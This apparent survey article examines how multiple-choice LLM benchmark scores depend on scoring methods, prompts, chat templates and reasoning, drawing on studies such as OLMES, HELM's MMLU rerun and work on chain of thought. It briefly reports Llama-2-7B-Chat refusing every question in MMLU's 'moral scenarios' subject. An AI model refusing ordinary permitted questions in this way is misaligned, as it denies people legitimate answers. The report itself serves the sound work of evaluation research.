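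Gu and colleagues found much smaller effects with hand-picked examples. They tested three variants, in which they replaced three of the five examples, changed "A." to "A)" and "Answer" to "Correct answer", or did both. Across five models and three benchmarks, no variant moved a score by more than 2.8 points, and the standard error of that score was 2.2 points. Both sets of examples spread the correct answers over the letters to avoid biasing the model toward A. The researchers expect larger effects from randomly drawn examples or unusual symbols.

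### Chat templates

Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations in which special markers surround each message. A chat template adds these markers to a prompt. It can conflict with log-likelihood scoring, which assumes that the answer comes immediately after the prompt. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Generated answer | 77.2% |
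| Chat template, five examples | Generated answer | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | Log-likelihood of the letters | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Log-likelihood of the letters | 21.1% |

A score of 21.1% is worse than guessing, although the model can clearly answer many of the questions correctly. Verma concludes that the template did not reliably put the letter at the position being scored. With a template, the two scoring methods differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so there is no standard correction. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) also found lower accuracy with the template on all six models in its main set-up.

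### Averaging over questions or over subjects

MMLU's 57 subjects differ in size, so an evaluator can average over all the questions or compute a score for each subject and average those scores. Suppose a model gets 50% of 1,500 law questions right and 80% of 100 physics questions. The average over questions is 51.9%, and the average over subjects is 65%.

The real effect is much smaller because MMLU has many subjects. Biderman and colleagues write that the choice between averaging over questions and averaging over subjects changes MMLU results by several percentage points, but Gu and colleagues measured a gap of at most 1.6 points across 15 models. Biderman and colleagues consider the average over questions correct because the official MMLU script computes it. In OLMES, Gu and colleagues follow Meta and average over subjects to represent the range of fields better.

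### Precision, batch size and software

Because computers round numbers, the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds them affects the last digits of the result. That order can change with the batch size, the number of prompts the GPU handles at once. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that the smallest disturbance from batching was 8,192 times as large in float16, a 16-bit number format, as in 32-bit numbers. It was 8 times as large in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, as in float16.

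Such a disturbance changes the chosen option only if two options nearly tie. In the glucose example, the log-probabilities of A and B differed by 0.15. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared a reference program with five other programs for running models. For most of the five, the top token's log-probability typically differed from the reference program's by less than 0.01.

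Gu and colleagues point out that the type of GPU can also flip the choice between two options with very close scores. They leave the possibility of counting such options as ties to future work.

Generated answers change more easily, because one different token can alter everything that follows. Pape and colleagues found that the choice of program changed one reasoning model's score on GSM8K by 16.6 points. They trace such differences partly to the programs' default settings and partly to rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the batch size and the number and type of GPUs changed a reasoning model's accuracy in bfloat16 by up to 9%.

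### Sampling error

The limited number of questions probably adds more uncertainty to log-likelihood scores than rounding does. If a model gets half of 1,000 questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points in each direction, and it is wider for smaller benchmarks. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with an open model from OpenAI on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

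Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their totals. Suppose one model beats another by 2 points on 1,000 questions. If they differ on 40 questions, and the first model is right on 30 of them, the lead is about three times its standard error. If they differ on 400 and the first is right on 210, the lead equals its standard error and could easily be chance. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from two published percentages, which is one reason to publish a model's result on every question.

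### Fixing the set-up in advance

OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and leaves the evaluator almost no choices. Its main rules are:

- Use the test questions if their answers are public, and otherwise the validation questions. Draw a fixed sample of 1,000 if there are more than 1,500, except on MMLU, where all 14,042 count.
- Use the published prompts, which mostly begin with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", and the same five hand-picked examples for every model.
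- In the cloze format, use the normalization rule assigned to the benchmark.
- Run both the cloze and the lettered format, and report the higher score.
- Keep the model's default precision, add a beginning-of-text token if the model requires one, and limit every input to 2,048 tokens.

On each benchmark, the assigned normalization gave scores within 1.1 points, on average, of those from the rule that worked best for each model.

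Reporting the higher score makes one standard usable for both weak and strong models, but it can mean comparing scores from different formats. Llama-2-7B's 54.2% on ARC-Challenge uses the cloze format, while Llama-2-13B's 67.3% uses the lettered format. The larger model leads by 13.1 points under OLMES, but by only 2.0 if both use the cloze format. Gu and colleagues mark the lettered scores in their results, and anyone who quotes those scores should mark them too.

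### What to publish with a score

Biderman and colleagues ask evaluators to release their code, exact prompts and model outputs. They also want evaluators to disclose how much they adjusted the prompts, inspect a small batch of results before a full run, and test differences for statistical significance. Evaluators should clearly mark scores copied from another paper, unless they can verify that the same code produced them.

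In the harness, `--limit` runs a test on a few questions, and `--log_samples` saves the result for each question. Each task file has a version number, which together with the software's version identifies the test even if developers later rewrite it.

Combining these requests with Verma's list for MMLU, a report of a log-likelihood score should state:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, tokenizer, numerical precision |
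| Questions | Dataset, test or validation part, sample and random seed |
| Prompt | Full text, chat template if any, solved examples and their order |
| Scoring | Cloze, lettered or hybrid format, position scored, normalization |
| Software | Harness, task version, program that ran the model, batch size |
| Result | Method of averaging, number of questions, standard error |

A report can state the core details briefly. For example, Biderman and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% ± 2.8 on ARC-Challenge with harness version 0.4.2, the cloze format, no solved examples and the raw sum. They also print the task files, so a reader can repeat the test.

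Results for individual questions can also reveal faults that are not visible in a total score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM, in which each answer was compared with the official record. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions because the order of rows in the data had changed. On another, the official answers from one family of models were empty.

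### HELM's rerun of MMLU

In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), HELM developers Mai and Liang tested how closely published MMLU scores match those from a common procedure. They gave every model the same five examples per subject and covered all 57 subjects. They had the models write a letter, because many online services provide no token probabilities. Only Claude models needed a different prompt. Claude 2 accepted only a conversation format, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until the researchers told it to give a single letter.

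The results differed from the developers' figures by up to 5.0 points:

| Model | Developer | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 |

All eight models available only as online services scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower on HELM than their developers had reported. Of the 17 models with public weights, 16 came within 2 points, and most of them scored slightly higher than reported. Developers of closed models may have chosen more favorable prompts, but HELM's exam-style prompt may also have suited their chat models poorly. Some developers had tested versions that outsiders could not use.

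Mai and Liang also criticize Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra for comparing the model's score of 90.04%, which it reached with written reasoning and a special procedure for uncertain answers, with GPT-4's ordinary 5-shot score of 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's own 5-shot score was 83.7%.

### When a standard becomes a target

Developers can train a model to suit a public standard. Some did this with Hugging Face's leaderboard by tuning models to the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. OLMES's prompts and examples are also public, so developers could tune models to them too.

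This is a good reason to vary a standard prompt occasionally, but it does little to justify having no standard. Without one, developers can adjust the test to the model, as in the Gemini comparison, and outsiders may never learn how. Tuning to a public format is easier to detect, because an evaluator can change the separators and see whether the score falls. Gu and colleagues' small changes to wording and examples provide a similar check. Evaluators can also train every model on the same task-relevant data before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

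### Do evaluators follow the standards?

Some do, including the developers of the dual-objective models, who used OLMES. But no single set-up has become standard. *Building on evaluation quicksand*, an Interconnects essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, blames incentives: companies adapt their tests to their own training, while open developers keep building new tools because they want full control. Epoch AI later found that four popular evaluation libraries each used a different prompt for GPQA-Diamond.

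Reporting is also incomplete. Pape and colleagues examined about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that authors rarely name the software that ran the model. According to Verma's summary, 9,018 of the papers ran language models locally, and only about 36% of those that released no code named the software. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. Four papers on traditional benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38.

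Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format and a public database to make such gaps in reporting visible. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, and 98% of them lacked the name of the platform that ran the model. It accepts incomplete and conflicting records, so it can keep both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores from 2023, along with the details that distinguish them.

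## Does the highest-scoring option match the answer the model would write?

The highest-scoring option often matches the answer the model would write, but not always, because log-likelihood scoring compares only the listed options, not everything the model might write. This matters most for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to reply conversationally. In an example from *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a chat model is asked for the least common multiple of 4 and 10. It begins with "Sure!", gives 40 as the result (the correct answer is 20), and then names option C. Letter scoring would compare A, B, C and D at the position of "Sure", before the model has stated any number, so the most probable letter may not be C.

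A model may also refuse to answer. Its reply then contains no option at all, but log-likelihood scoring still selects one.

### Mismatches in early chat models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option the model chooses in its written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues, and presented each question ten times with the options in a different order each time.

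Searching the text for fixed strings correctly identified the chosen option in only 55% of a sample of survey replies, so the researchers trained a version of Mistral 7B on replies they had labelled by hand. This classifier was right 99% of the time. They used a similar classifier for the MMLU replies.

On MMLU, the prompt told the models to give only a single letter. These are the results without solved examples:

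| Model | Mismatch between letter and text | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The mismatch rates are much larger than the differences in accuracy. A mismatch doesn't affect the score if the highest-scoring letter and the written answer are both wrong, and a point lost on one question can cancel a point gained on another. Similar accuracies therefore don't show that the methods agree. Mistral 7B v0.1's accuracies are within a percentage point of each other, although the two methods gave different answers on about one question in seven.

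Llama-2-7B-Chat scored higher when graded on the text it wrote than on its most probable answer letter, even though it refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Text scoring gave it no points for these 895 questions, about 6% of the test, while letter scoring still gave it a point whenever the correct letter was the most probable.

Refusals were more common on the survey questions, where Llama-2-7B-Chat declined to answer about half the time and its mismatch rate reached 66.2%. But many mismatches were unrelated to refusals. Telling the models to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch, but showing them a template with the sample answer "C" mostly increased it. With this template, C was Llama-2-70B-Chat's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

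### Which answer is steadier?

*Look at the Text* is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, who tested whether small changes to a question alter the answer. They introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured the entropy of each model's answers. Entropy is zero if the answer is always the same and rises as the answers vary more.

Reordering the options had the largest effect. With the options reordered, the entropy of Gemma 7B's answers was 0.87 for the top-scoring letter and 0.56 for the written text. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 1.04 and 0.68. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose two answers rarely differed, both were 0.52. In the models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers also favored particular positions less than the letter scores did, even after the letter scores were statistically corrected for that preference.

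Gemma's mismatch rate was 56.8%, and its MMLU accuracy was 30.2% when scored by letter and 50.8% when scored by the text it wrote. Scoring the first token was part of the problem, because Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made the letter its third token. But when Wang and colleagues scored the third token instead, the results were only slightly steadier, and still less steady than those from the text.

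A later study, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for another model. It tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,800 MMLU questions and varied a sentence about the model's identity, such as "You are a migrant." The average standard deviation of the model's scores was 0.013 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.020 with generated answers. The two studies changed different parts of the prompt, so they don't directly contradict each other. The later study also allowed a little randomness in generation, which can add variation to the text but not to the log-likelihoods.

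A model's text output can also be steady without being valid. Llama-2-7B-Chat's text showed no preference for any option position on "moral scenarios", but only because the model refused every question.

### How the prompt can close the gap

If a model tends to write an introduction before its answer, the evaluator can put one in the prompt. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, ended their letter-scoring prompt with "The correct answer is". On MMLU, Llama-2-7B-Chat's highest-scoring letter then matched its generated answer on 81.4% of questions, compared with 48.6% in *My Answer is C*. A letter follows this phrase more naturally than "Sure" does, though the studies also differ in other ways.

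Lyu and colleagues also showed that generated answers don't always score higher. They tested ten models, some of them base models. On MMLU, nine of the ten scored higher in the hybrid format than with generated answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, scored 46.3% in the hybrid format and 40.0% with generated answers. On TruthfulQA, seven of the ten scored higher with generated answers.

When the prompt is clear, the written answers of more recent models can match their most probable letters every time. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models reading questions with lettered options. Every written answer they could extract matched the model's most probable letter.

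The same models failed badly when the prompt contained two requests. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including the instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

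The software still turned these tiny probabilities into a forecast. Guo and colleagues judged the forecasts by AUC, which here is the chance that a question the reader got right has a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. The three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49, and guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", most of the probability moved to the numbers and the average AUC rose to 0.62.

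A low total probability is a warning sign, but the ranking can still be informative. In another test, the Qwen3 models were prompted to judge whether their own answers were true or false. The words "True" and "False" had a median total probability of at most about 10⁻⁷, yet comparing their probabilities gave an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the options' total probability, the most probable token overall and the text the model then writes. The harness's greedy-match check helps with the second.

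### Large differences in 2026

The two methods can still give different scores for newer models. In an audit of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on the multiple-choice questions of RedSage-Bench. Gemma-4-31B scored 86.6% by log-likelihood and 45.7% by its written answers, while Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2% and 85.9%. These are extreme cases, and the median gap for the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

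Both gaps may have causes other than a difference in knowledge. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may have raised its text score. Gemma-4's text score came from a program that searches for fixed patterns and can miss correct answers. On another benchmark, the official software could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the tests and used a language model to read the replies, Gemma-4 rose five places among the ten models on RedSage-Bench.

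How an answer is extracted from a model's reply can affect the score more than the choice between using probabilities and using text. The same replies from Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when the whole reply had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The official software also stopped each reply at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6's reasoning before it had given an answer.

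### The scoring method or the hidden options?

Some comparisons change two things at once, because they show the options to a model that writes its answer but hide them when scoring log-likelihoods. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, tested four instruction-tuned models on 12,751 questions from Spanish healthcare exams. For written answers, the prompt listed the options and asked for a number. For log-likelihood scoring, the researchers evaluated each option's text separately and averaged over its tokens. The table shows accuracy on the English version, without solved examples:

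| Model | Written answer | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.15% | 54.15% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.59% | 52.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.43% | 45.25% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.55% | 47.86% |

Correa-Guillén and colleagues suggest that the models did worse partly because they could not compare the options or eliminate the wrong ones. Gu and colleagues' ARC-Challenge results support this explanation. Llama 3 70B scored almost 25 points lower in the cloze format than in the lettered one, even though both use log-likelihoods. Hiding the options could therefore account for most of the 29-point gap for Llama-3.1-70B, although the benchmarks and models differ.

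Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects better in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They used a language model to turn each option into a full statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is [option]." They had 95 models score these statements without seeing the original question or the list of options, and compared the results with the models' written answers to the usual multiple-choice prompt.

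Written answers improved sharply with model size, while the ranking of statements improved slowly. Many small models did better with statements, and large models did much better with written answers. In a control on 51 models, the researchers scored each option's text after a prompt that contained the question and all the options. Accuracy then rose with size at about the same rate as for written answers, and the difference in rates was not statistically significant.

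The slow improvement therefore seems to come from removing the multiple-choice context, not from using probabilities. However, the correlation between the two methods' scores was only 0.54, so an individual model can still do much better with one method than with the other.

### Which answer should count?

Users receive generated text, which is a strong reason to test it. If a chatbot refuses a question, its most probable answer letter is little guide to what a user will see. This is especially important in studies of opinions or safety, where the refusal may be the main result. But a low score on generated text can also come from an unusual reply style or a faulty extraction program, so evaluators need to read a sample of replies before they trust the score.

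A model's probabilities can reflect knowledge that its written answers don't show. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) tested whether models can pick out a scientific paper's actual hypothesis from alternatives. Likelihood-based scoring ranked the real hypothesis above a given rival 69% to 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, reached 68.8%. Scoring based on the models' raw outputs worked better than asking the models to judge the hypotheses.

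This kind of knowledge may be of little use to someone who sees only the model's replies. It may also partly reflect wording, since Bondielli and colleagues caution that likelihoods remain sensitive to how each statement is phrased. Written answers are therefore better evidence of how a chat model behaves, while probabilities are more useful for base models and for research on what a model has learned.

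### Dropping the options

Both methods usually show the model a list of options that includes the correct answer, but a user would rarely provide such a list. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) proposes giving the model only the question. The model writes an answer, and a second language model decides whether it means the same as a reference answer. Comparing the two answers is easier than judging correctness without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

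To show why the options are a concern, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

Correct and incorrect options evidently differ in ways that a model can learn. After being trained to answer from the options alone, Qwen3-4B reached 93% accuracy on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag filtered to reduce such problems. These results don't prove that models use the same shortcuts in an ordinary test. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, though this is still more than twice chance.

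Chandak and colleagues then compared several grading methods on difficult problems from MATH, a benchmark whose written answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Method | Agreement with the true grade |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
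| A much larger model judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Cloze format, scored by log-likelihood | 0.07 |

Most errors in the ordinary multiple-choice test occurred when models picked the right option but could not produce the answer themselves. The cloze format also hides the options, but its results were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem, probably in part because the model has no room to write out its working.

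The researchers also graded replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand, and found that recent models could judge whether a reply matched the reference answer about as reliably as a second person could. With answer matching instead of multiple choice, some models changed places in the rankings, and scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

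Not every question works without its options, as the earlier example of the heaviest animal shows. Chandak and colleagues had to remove more than half of the questions because they were too vague or had several correct answers, and the rest were mostly about science and mathematics. The researchers also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once.

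## What does the method miss by leaving no room for reasoning?

Log-likelihood scoring takes a model's answer before the model has written anything. This matters little for questions of pure recall, such as naming a country's capital. It can lower accuracy a lot on questions that take several steps, because the model cannot write out intermediate results and use them to reach its answer.

### One run or many

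A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 32 in the case of OLMo 7B. A letter's score comes from the last position of the prompt, so the whole calculation has to fit into those layers. Consider this question:

```
A theater has 23 rows of 17 seats, and 148 seats are taken.
How many seats are free?
A. 233
B. 243
C. 253
D. 391
Answer:
```

The solution takes two steps, 23 × 17 = 391 and 391 − 148 = 243. When the harness scores the letters, the model has to multiply, subtract and match the result to B in a single forward pass. It can keep the 391 only in its activations, and a later layer has to use it from there.

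A model that writes can begin with "23 × 17 = 391". Because written tokens join the input, the model can read the 391 in its later runs. It then only has to subtract two numbers that both appear in the text. If the multiplication is too hard, the model can split it into 230 + 161. In a 32-layer model, an answer that follows 40 written tokens can depend on up to 41 × 32 = 1,312 layers in sequence.

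A model can solve some two-step problems in one run. An early layer may produce a result that a later layer uses, and a large model may remember common products. The options can also make an exact calculation unnecessary. If the wrong ones were 43, 643 and 2,043, a rough estimate of 400 − 150 would be enough.

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) studies models whose predictions collapse onto a single label, and suggests a similar reason why written reasoning helps. To answer directly, a model must complete a deduction of several steps while predicting one token, whereas written reasoning spreads the steps over many tokens. The paper calls this connection speculative.

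Some experimental evidence fits this explanation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated planning from execution. In the theater question, planning means turning the words into 23 × 17 − 148, and execution means calculating the result. Writing out the steps helped mainly with execution, which produces the intermediate results. Models did even better when they wrote only the plan and an external program solved it.

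### Why can't an evaluator just add "Let's think step by step"?

Evaluators commonly get a model to write a chain of thought either by showing it solved examples that include the reasoning or by adding a phrase such as "think step by step" to the question. Sprague and colleagues base their versions of these prompts on 2022 papers by Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues, respectively.

Both prompts are meant for a model that will then write. Some evaluators instead add the phrase and score the letters at the next position, before the model has written anything. In September 2026, Li, Qiu and Xu tested this shortcut in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*. They gave their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 4,241 test questions of ScienceQA, a science benchmark with two to five lettered options per question.

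| Procedure | Accuracy | Choices of the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Score the letters, no phrase | 80.76% | 52.30% |
| Add "Let me think step by step." and score the letters at once | 45.48% | 94.08% |
| Add the phrase, let the model write, extract its answer | 75.24% | 42.09% |

The phrase lowered the score by 35 points, and the model chose the first option almost every time. To test whether that option's content mattered, the researchers shuffled the text of the options in five ways. The model still chose the first one 93.54% of the time, and its accuracy was 45.78%. Always choosing the first option would have scored 40%, partly because more than half of the questions have only two options. The first option was always labeled A, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the position from one for the letter.

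Letting the model write recovered most of the loss, but the model still scored 5.5 points below its direct score. Much of that gap came from 215 replies, about 5% of the test, that Li and colleagues counted as wrong because the program found no answer in them. Accuracy on the remaining replies was about 79%, so reasoning brought no clear benefit on these questions.

The low score after the phrase could mean that the model no longer had the answer, or that the letters no longer reflected it. To find out, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for each prompt to predict the correct option from the 3,584 internal values that the model uses to compute its next-token probabilities. The probe was right on 84.27% of the test questions without the phrase and 78.94% with it, so in most cases these values still contained the information needed to choose the right answer.

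A probe learns from examples with known answers, so it shows what someone can extract from the model's internal values, but not whether the model uses that information. However, another experiment also suggests that the problem is in the output stage. The researchers used 3,000 examples to fine-tune only the part of the model that converts internal values into token probabilities. The letter score after the phrase rose from 45.48% to 70.90%, while the direct score hardly changed.

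On the questions with images, the phrase raised the combined probability of words that often open an explanation, such as "First" and "Let", from about 4% to 15%. The letters' combined probability fell to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, a fourteenth of its earlier value. This low total alone can't explain the collapse, because the total was also tiny without the phrase, and letter scoring still got 83.49% of these questions right.

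The phrase also changed the ranking among the letters. In a sample of 200 questions, the phrase barely affected the correct letter's probability when the correct option came first, but lowered it sharply when that option came later. In one question, the correct option, C, had a probability of 0.904 without the phrase, while A had 0.980 with it.

The wording of the request made a large difference:

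| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy by letter | Choices of the first option | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.76% | 52.30% | 84.27% |
| "Reasoning:" | 77.18% | 56.17% | 82.60% |
| "Let's reason step by step." | 52.77% | 85.76% | 79.89% |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | 52.49% | 86.49% | 79.96% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 49.19% | 90.10% | 79.86% |

A prompt ending that clearly invites a long explanation lowers accuracy the most. When the model was allowed to write, its accuracy ranged from 76.75% to 87.46% across eleven endings, so with some endings it was more accurate than under direct scoring.

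Results also varied between benchmarks and models:

| Benchmark | Model | No phrase | Phrase added, letters scored at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.48% | 28.47% |
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.02% | 46.73% |
| MMMU, ten subjects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.90% | 31.82% |
| ScienceQA, questions with images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.14% | 63.06% |
| MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.31% | 99.11% |

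On MMBench, the phrase raised the score by 5.8 points. Li and colleagues do not report how often the model chose the first option on this benchmark, so a preference for one position may have happened to match the correct answers. The number of options also matters. On ScienceQA questions with images, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 26.9 points with two options and 14.2 with four.

These models all take images and come from only two families, so the size of the loss may not carry over to text-only models. Even so, if the prompt asks for reasoning, the evaluator should score the answer that comes after the reasoning. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) does this by replacing "Answer:" with a request to think step by step and finish with "The answer is [X]". Its program then takes the last valid answer in the text.

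*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* recommends counting how often a model predicts each label before concluding from a near-chance score that the model can't reason. In the ScienceQA test, the model predicted A 94% of the time, so counting labels would have exposed the problem immediately.

### How much can direct answers hide?

The loss from direct answering depends heavily on the questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, compared direct answers with chain of thought on MMLU and on their own harder version of it, which has 12,032 questions. The figures are percentages:

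| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoned | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

On MMLU, reasoning added at most 1.5 points and lowered the scores of the two smallest models by almost 4. On MMLU-Pro, it raised every model's score and cut GPT-4o's error rate from 46.5% to 27.4%. Direct answers also hid differences between models. Reasoning widened GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Phi-3-medium from 0.9 points to 8.0.

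Not all the direct scores came from log-likelihoods, because OpenAI's chat services don't return the probabilities that the harness needs. The two GPT-4 models probably wrote their letters instead. The comparison therefore measures the value of reasoning, since a model doesn't reason either when it writes a letter immediately or when the harness scores the letters.

MMLU-Pro's construction also favors reasoning. Wang and colleagues started with MMLU and removed every question that more than four of eight smaller models had answered correctly. This removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added problems from science and engineering collections, many of which require long calculations. An evaluator should therefore expect a gain of less than 19 points on an ordinary exam.

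### Where reasoning helps little

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. Across 1,218 comparisons, chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

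Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but by little or nothing on ARC, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and WinoGrande. This limits what log-likelihood scoring misses, because evaluators often use it on the last four benchmarks, while GSM8K and MATH require written answers anyway.

On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. An evaluator could use the equals sign to roughly identify the questions on which direct scoring is most misleading. This would miss some, such as those in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, which ask for two separate judgments in one answer.

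The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the small gains elsewhere. Chain of thought also brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, which asks for short written answers, even though its questions require several steps. Sprague and colleagues point out that reasoning uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts.

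Reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave after reasoning through MMLU-Pro questions. The experts attributed 35% to missing knowledge, 39% to faulty reasoning, and 12% to calculation errors.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, to judge whether their own answers were correct. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, judged 80% to 84% of its answers correctly when the facts came from its training data, and 53% to 55% when the questions were about events after its release. Chain-of-thought prompts raised the models' confidence on unfamiliar facts without making their judgments more reliable. The questions about later events were especially hard because the researchers had removed any that a model answered correctly even once in 11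 attempts.

### Models built to reason

Most of this evidence comes from models that reason only when prompted. Developers have since trained many models to write long reasoning before they answer, and they leave room for that reasoning in their tests. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an MMLU-Pro test in which models can write up to 8,192 tokens. The program that extracts the answer has to ignore text such as "A: Let's think step by step", where the A stands for "answer", not the first option.

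The gap between a reasoning model's scores with and without reasoning can be very large, as it was for Qwen3.6-35B in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues. That comparison also changed the scoring method, so it shows only roughly how much reasoning contributed.

More reasoning doesn't always raise a score. According to Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 89.8% at high reasoning effort and 89.5% at low effort. The model may have been close to the highest score the benchmark allows. It still reasons at low effort, so the small difference doesn't show how well it would do if it had to choose a letter immediately.

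### What did the 2024 leaderboard measure?

When Hugging Face launched the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024, reasoning prompts were already about two years old. It chose several benchmarks specifically to test reasoning. Yet EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations* lists four of the six as multiple-choice tasks, which the harness scores by log-likelihood. Hugging Face gives the detailed settings:

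| Benchmark | Content | Solved examples | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 5 | Log-likelihood, `acc` |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0 | Log-likelihood, `acc_norm` |
| MuSR | Long problems, such as murder mysteries | 0 | Log-likelihood, `acc_norm` |
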